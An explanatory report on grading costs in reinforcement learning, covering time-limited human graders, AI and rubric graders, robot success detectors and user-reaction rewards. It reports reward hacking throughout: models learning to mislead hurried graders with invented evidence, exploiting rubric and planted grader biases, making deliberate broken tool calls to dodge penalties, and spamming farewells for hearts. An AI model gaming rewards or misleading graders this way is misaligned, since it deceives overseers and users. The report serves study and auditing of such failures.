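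The success labels worked because the algorithm estimated when each success occurred. It first set the reward in each successful episode to 0 before a certain time and 1 after it, and treated all unlabelled episodes as failures. It then split the episodes into two halves, trained a classifier on each, and used each classifier to relabel the other half. Unlabelled episodes were just as useful alongside step labels. A method that used both did about as well with the smallest set of step labels as with eight times as many.

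These figures don't include the labels used to choose the reward model. To compare versions of it, Konyushkova and colleagues labelled the steps of another 59 to 101 episodes per task, more than the step-labelled training set in every task. The methods that trained on success labels also relied on this extra set, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do without any step labels.

The labelled episodes were also all successes. At a 2% success rate, a person would have to look at about 10,000 attempts to find 200 successes.

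### What people miss in three or ten minutes

A developer can also save grading time by giving graders less time for each episode. Training may then reward work that only looks good at a glance. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people with a time limit could judge a language model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

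In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long text and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people hired online, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

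| Task and training reward | Time limit | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 3 minutes | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

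After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although barely more of them were correct. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They spent at least as long grading as before, using the full three minutes both times and slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The trained model invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed all three to five of a grader's tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

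None of the training rewards came from these graders. The reward model for the question task was trained on judgments people made without a time limit, and the general reward model was trained on public votes on chatbot answers. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate the graders in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The study therefore shows what people with a time limit miss, but it does not compare training on quick grades with training on careful ones.

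Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code cut each text to fewer than 500 tokens during training, which by their estimate left 86 to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models did not see the text at all. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so training could reward only persuasive arguments.

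Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They did not repeat the tests with human graders or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

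The version of the critique on LessWrong includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The original paper didn't explain this, and readers took its setup to be ordinary training. Still, the reply makes the experiment more relevant to hurried grading, because a grader with three minutes for a 15-minute text is in nearly the same position as a reward model that never sees the text. The size of the effect is doubtful, at least for the questions, but a developer who gives graders too little time to check the work should expect a similar problem.

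### Many quick grades or a few careful ones

The measure $u$ allows a first comparison of quick and careful grading. Before training with the task's own reward model, graders in the question task were wrong 42.9% of the time and took three minutes, so $u$ is about 0.007. Suppose a careful grader takes 18 minutes, enough to read the whole text and check the answer, and is wrong 10% of the time. Then $u$ is about 0.036, so the learner gets about five times as much from each minute of careful grading. The 10% is an assumption, but even at 30%, careful grading would still teach the learner slightly more per minute.

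For easy judgements, however, quick grading is more efficient. If people judging a short clip make 10% errors in five seconds and 5% in 30 seconds, the quick judgements are worth nearly five times as much per minute. Careful grading becomes more worthwhile when episodes are expensive, because each extra grade needs another episode.

The calculation assumes that graders' errors are random, but training makes them less so. Once a policy has learned what convinces graders, adding more graders can make the result less accurate. Before training, people approved 41.0% of the wrong answers in the first row of the table. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and people judged independently, a majority vote of three would lower this to about 37%. After training, people approved 65.1%, and the same vote would raise this to 72%. With more than half of all judgements wrong, a learner trained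 on them would be pushed towards wrong answers, and more grades would strengthen that push.

A time limit that is long enough at the start may therefore be too short later. A developer could check for this by having someone regrade a random sample without a limit. A hundred careful grades at 18 minutes each take 30 hours and measure the error rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. The error rate in the first row rose by more than three times that much.

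A developer can also give different attempts different amounts of time. Suppose a grader spends one minute on each of 1,000 attempts to reject the obvious failures, then another 20 minutes on each of the 300 that remain. This takes about 117 hours, compared with 333 if every attempt got 20 minutes. The extra time goes to attempts that look good, which are the ones where a misleading policy does harm. The drawback is that a good attempt that looks bad at first is rejected without a closer check.

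Better pay may encourage care, but it raises the wage in the cost formula. Wen and colleagues paid graders $3 for a correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. The graders were wrong 42.9% of the time, only a little better than chance, even though they earned an average of about $47 for an hour of grading.

### Tools for graders

Software can help people judge more behaviour in the same time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface that sorts clips into groups of similar behaviour and shows the groups as a circular chart. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't fit, and says which group is better. The program then draws pairs of clips from the two groups as training data, for example eight pairs from a group of five and a group of eight.

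Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each, teaching a simulated hopper to move. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the new interface, and 10.8% of those were wrong, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise one. If all the preferences were independent, this would be about twice as much information per minute. The average reward of the policies trained with the new interface was 61% higher, but with ten people the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the new interface more tiring, and they needed 30 minutes in total to practice with both interfaces, compared with 21 minutes of grading on each.

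Preferences drawn from the same two groups are not independent, and simulations suggest that each is less useful than a preference from a separate comparison. When the program chose the groups, 400 group comparisons produced about 1,200 preferences and a higher average reward than 400 pairwise comparisons, but the difference in reward was not significant. For the same number of preferences, the program's groups did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups that a simulated user chose to cover the range from bad to good behaviour did slightly better than ordinary pairs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing all the behaviour at once and choosing varied comparisons.

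Graders can easily sort clips of a hopping robot at a glance, but not long texts or programs. To help with these, researchers have tried giving graders model-written critiques, automatically generated tests, debates between models, and tasks broken into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work did not test the tools on the subtle errors that mislead people.

Even a small improvement in accuracy would justify the time a tool takes. Graders in the programming task spent nine minutes on each program and were wrong 31.3% of the time. If reading a critique added a minute, the critique would be worth that time once it lowered the error rate to about 30.3%. This holds only if the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the policy's. If a critique supports the policy's false argument, reading it would take the extra minute and make the grader more confident in a wrong grade.

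A tool could warn the grader when the model is misleading, instead of helping the grader check the work. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained.

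## Letting AI graders and user behaviour supply part of the grades

Even with tools, a paid person still has to grade each episode. A developer can also get most of the grades from other sources, which lowers $f$, the share of episodes that paid people grade. A language model can score an agent's work, a vision model can score a robot's behaviour from video, and users show by their behaviour whether a product helped them.

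| Substitute | What it takes in | What it returns | Human work that remains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader | the task, the agent's work and written criteria | a score, or a verdict on each criterion | writing the criteria and checking a sample of grades | credits work that only appears to meet the criteria |
| Success detector for robots | images of the attempt and a description of the task | success or failure, or a progress score | demonstrations, corrections and checks | passes attempts that come close |
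| User behaviour | accepted suggestions, reactions, follow-up messages | a reward for each suggestion or reply | choosing the signals and watching for side effects | rewards whatever gets a click |

### From written principles to AI grades

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless using about ten written principles instead of any human labels of harmful replies. The chatbot first answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply against a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained it on the rewritten replies. It then wrote two replies to each prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of how helpful replies were.

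Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. This may be partly because the instructions changed. The workers who supplied the earlier labels had rewarded evasive replies, while those who compared the finished chatbots were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. AI graders also make the standard easier to change, because developers can edit the principles instead of collecting new human labels.

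In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 models to compare labels from AI with labels from people. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. To compare two summaries of a post, the AI grader reads the post and both summaries, explains its view, and gives a probability for each choice. It then repeats this with the summaries in the opposite order, because the order influences its answer. On pairs where the human rater had been confident, the grader agreed with the human 78% of the time.

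People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and adjusting for length reduced the figures to 59% and 61%.

The AI label was also much cheaper. At GPT-4's prices at the time, Lee and colleagues calculated

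$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

for two readings of 830 tokens, each with a 61-token explanation. A commercial annotation service would have charged about $0.67 to have a person read the same 304 words. For the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset, that is about $5,500 instead of $62,000.

An AI grader's agreement with people was an imperfect guide to its usefulness. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%), but the policies trained with them did equally well. With simpler instructions, the AI labels agreed with people slightly less often but produced a more accurate reward model. Even so, people preferred the resulting summaries only 41% of the time. A developer therefore has to train a policy with an AI grader and have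 people judge the result to find out how good the grader is.

Lee and colleagues also had the AI grader score responses from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. People preferred this version to the one with a reward model 60% of the time when both used the same small grader. Scoring each new response directly avoids relying on a reward model whose training data can go out of date, but the grader's standards can still be wrong for new kinds of responses.

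### Scoring against a rubric

Many developers now give the AI grader a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular task. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the data company Scale AI describe the usual calculation. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion applies to the response and to 0 if it does not, and the reward is

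$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a medical answer should name the right drug (weight 5) and mention a side effect (3), and should not recommend a dangerous dose (−2). An answer that names the drug, omits the side effect and gives a safe dose scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often several AI graders agreed with the majority of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table gives their results for medical questions as shares of all single-criterion judgements.

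| AI grader | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly credits a criterion | Wrongly denies a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The weaker graders mostly err by giving too much credit. Even a strong grader like GPT-OSS-120B makes frequent small mistakes. On a rubric with ten criteria, it would agree with the panel on all ten only 44% of the time if errors are independent, though one wrong criterion usually changes the total very little.

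The panel's macro-F1 scores against human experts were 79.4 to 81.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is within the range of agreement between human graders. The 92% measures agreement with other AI models, whose own agreement with people is lower.

### When the policy exploits the AI grader

Those error rates come from an untrained policy's responses. Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a small language model with the graders as its reward and tracked the errors. Every 25 training steps, they measured how much of the policy's newly gained credit on the criteria all three panel members rejected.

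With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science questions. The training reward kept climbing, but the reward according to the panel levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science. On a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker grader was best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

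Most of the wrong credit followed simple patterns. The grader might give credit when a response contained only one of the two things a criterion asked for, infer a claim the response never made, or accept a related topic in place of the exact point. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many.

Having a panel grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning to follow the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the checkpoint the panel rated best, whereas the training reward was still at or near its peak when training ended.

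A better grader does not help if the rubric leaves something out. On the medical task with the stronger grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

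This is a reason to keep some whole-episode grades, because a person giving an answer one overall grade can mark it down for padding even if nobody thought to write a criterion against it. However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people compare the two policies, and they ran each configuration only once.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in an AI grader to see when a policy would find it. The reward was

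$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the response has some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. Because they tracked both parts separately, they could date the start of the exploitation.

On an instruction-following task, the policy began to exploit a preference for certain words at about step 116, one for a certain format at step 301, and one for self-praise at step 478. The more often a feature occurred in good responses early in training, the sooner the policy exploited it. If good responses tend to contain the favoured words anyway, ordinary training makes those words more common, and the policy receives the bonus sooner. Once the policy began to exploit a feature, that feature usually became at least 40% more frequent over the next 100 steps.

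Training with a biased reward could leave the model worse than it was before training. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean reward, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. In two of the eight combinations of task and bias, though, the policy went the whole run without finding the bonus.

Researchers have proposed changes to the rubric that make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so the policy cannot rely on any one of them. Removing 30 to 50% worked best. The method cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a policy would exploit a rubric and then repairs the rubric. Both methods take computing time but need no human grades.

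### AI graders for long tasks

The potential saving is largest for agents that work for hours. At the GPT-4 price that Lee and colleagues used, an AI grader could read a record of 100,000 tokens for $3. An expert paid $80 an hour would need five hours and cost $400. At these rates, the 20,000 attempts in the office example would cost $60,000 with an AI grader and $8 million with experts.

It is much less clear how accurate such grades would be, because Mahmoud and colleagues and Wang and colleagues graded single responses. In a long record, the evidence of cheating may be one command among thousands, and a grader would have to find it to apply a criterion such as "fixed the bug without copying the solution". Just as a grader can infer a claim that a response never made, it could accept, without checking, an agent's report that it ran the tests.

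### Success detectors for robots

HIL-SERL's success detectors needed about five minutes of examples for each new task. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can instead work from a written description of the task.

*VLAW* (2026) shows such a model 16 frames from each attempt and asks whether the robot succeeded. The model answered "yes" too often, even after some training for the task. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the number of false successes. This stricter rule can only increase the number of real successes missed, and the plain yes-or-no answer had already missed 7 of 22 in their small test.

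*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to judge the attempt a success. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the models they were built from, and worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models. A developer should therefore test a specialised detector on the robot's own attempts before relying on it.

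*RoboReward* (2026) includes examples of grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and only 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot pulled a drawer open as asked.

Missed successes and false successes affect training differently. If the detector misses 7 of 22 real successes, a success is rewarded 68% of the time. The robot will still learn the task, but more slowly, as long as failures are rewarded less often. Random false successes are also tolerable, since a failure that passes 5% of the time still earns far less reward on average than a success. But if holding the monkey above the towel passes 90% of the time, hovering earns more reward than putting the monkey down. The robot will learn to hover, and the measured success rate will rise from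 68% to 90% while the real one falls to zero.

A robot can still learn from a detector that makes such errors. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model compared pairs of camera images and estimated how much closer the robot had come to its goal. On four real tasks, success rates rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Human help during practice made learning 50% more efficient and raised success rates to as high as 100%.

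Grading 200 episodes by hand at ten seconds each would have taken 33 minutes, so the model saved little grading time. It probably helped more with credit assignment, because it rewarded progress during each attempt.

### Accepted code and heart emojis

Users of a product examine its output for their own purposes, much as a robot's operator watches the robot anyway. If the users' reactions serve as grades, the developer pays nothing for $w$ or $j$.

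The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it; the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. If users saw suggestions for only 1% of those requests and each took five seconds to grade, paid graders would need more than 5,500 hours to grade one day's suggestions.

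Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if $p$ is above 25%. Because the policy gradient needs episodes from the current policy, Cursor sends each new version to users and collects their responses within 1.5 to 2 hours.

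The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions. In tests with users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Checking whether an edit survives is closer to careful grading than checking whether someone pressed a key, but a programmer may keep a bad edit because nobody has noticed the fault.

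Composer found two ways to exploit the reward. The training system originally discarded episodes with invalid tool calls (commands to read a file or run a program), so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Making no suggestion also earns zero in the simplified Tab reward, but it is often the right choice there, whereas a user who has asked Composer for an edit usually wants one. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the rate of edits had fallen.

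Users give feedback within an hour on most of Composer's current tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer on their own, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete result. That feedback would be close to a grade for a whole episode.

Meta used an even simpler signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so collecting the 100,000 hearts in the million-example training set takes about 100 million replies. By the earlier formula, a label that is positive once in a thousand replies carries about 0.011 bits, a twelfth of what a pass-or-fail grade carries at a 2% pass rate. A missing heart is also weak evidence about quality,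 since users leave most good replies unmarked.

Han and colleagues gave the predicted hearts either a small or a large weight in the reward, alongside models of helpfulness and safety. Both of those models had learned from paid annotators, so this project still needed human labels. Live tests covered at least a million prompts for each version:

| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
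|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and at the higher weight it sometimes said goodbye over and over for no reason. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had learned to give farewells high scores. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

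The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. A careful grader would have checked the facts and approved the justified refusals. Hearts correlated with users returning to the chatbot in the following weeks, which is useful to Meta, but people may return to a chatbot that flatters them.

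### Auditing machine grades

People can check an AI grader by regrading a small random sample of its episodes. If the AI grades 100,000 episodes and people regrade 2% of them, they regrade 2,000 episodes. At ten minutes each and $30 an hour, this takes about 333 hours and costs $10,000. Grading all the episodes by hand would take 16,667 hours and cost $500,000.

The audit shows how far the machine's average is off. With $a_i$ for the AI grade of episode $i$, $y_i$ for the human grade, $N$ for all episodes and $n$ for the audited ones, the corrected average is

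$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (y_i - a_i).$$

Suppose the AI grader passes 60% of all episodes. In the audit, people reject 180 of its 1,200 passes and approve 40 of its 800 fails. The correction is (40 − 180)/2,000 = −7 percentage points, so the true pass rate is about 53%. The standard error is 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 points for the 2,000 human grades alone. People would have to grade about 4,700 episodes to get the same precision without the AI grader, so for measuring the average, the 100,000 AI grades replace about 2,700 human ones.

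Correcting the AI grader's average would barely change what the policy learns. Every AI pass would count as 0.85 (the share of passes that people confirm) and every fail as 0.05, so the episodes would stay in the same order. To improve the reward, the auditors have to find out which kinds of episodes the AI grader gets wrong.

They also have to find out in time. If the 100,000 episodes come from 500 updates of 200 episodes each, a 2% audit covers four episodes per update. Once an exploit appears in 10% of episodes, the chance of seeing it is 34% in any one update and more than 98% over ten. That should be soon enough if exploits spread over about 100 steps, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. An exploit that appears in only 0.5% of episodes has about a 50% chance of going unseen for 35 updates. Auditors also need enough time for each episode, because the audit fails if the policy's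 work misleads them too.

### Dividing the grades between people and machines

A random audit is good for measurement, but a developer may prefer to have people grade the items the AI grader handles worst. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes pipelines that send difficult items to people and most of the rest to an AI grader. Its rule of thumb is that human data has high noise but low bias. People make many mistakes that average out, whereas a biased AI grader repeats its bias in every grade.

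Routing hard episodes to people does little by itself when people grade only 2% of all episodes. Suppose the AI grader gets 95% of 90,000 easy episodes right and 70% of 10,000 hard ones, for a total of 7,500 wrong grades. If people are right 90% of the time and replace the grades of 2,000 hard episodes, they remove 400 errors, or about 5%. If they replace the grades of 2,000 episodes chosen at random, they add about 50 errors, because the AI grader is right 92.5% of the time on average. Having people grade all 10,000 hard episodes would take 1,667 hours and still leave the 4,500 errors on easy ones.

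Human grades have more effect when they are used to change the machine grader, because one new criterion in a rubric affects every later grade. In Ye and Benton's experiments, feedback from an expert model repeatedly corrected a cheaper grader in this way. A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports work with mathematical guarantees for recovering people's preferences from many biased AI labels and a few good human ones.

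Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference well within chance. However, they already had human labels for the whole dataset, so the AI labels had little to add. The result may not apply to a developer with 2,000 human labels and 98,000 AI labels.

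It is also unclear whether the hardest episodes make the best examples for a grader. Ye and Benton tried choosing the examples for their marking guides by how much the cheap grader's repeated scores varied, or by how far it disagreed with the expert. Neither method worked better than choosing at random. Two guides written from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average, so it was more useful to write many guides and keep the best. The expert's grades for comparing guides can be reused, so trying another guide requires no further expert grading.
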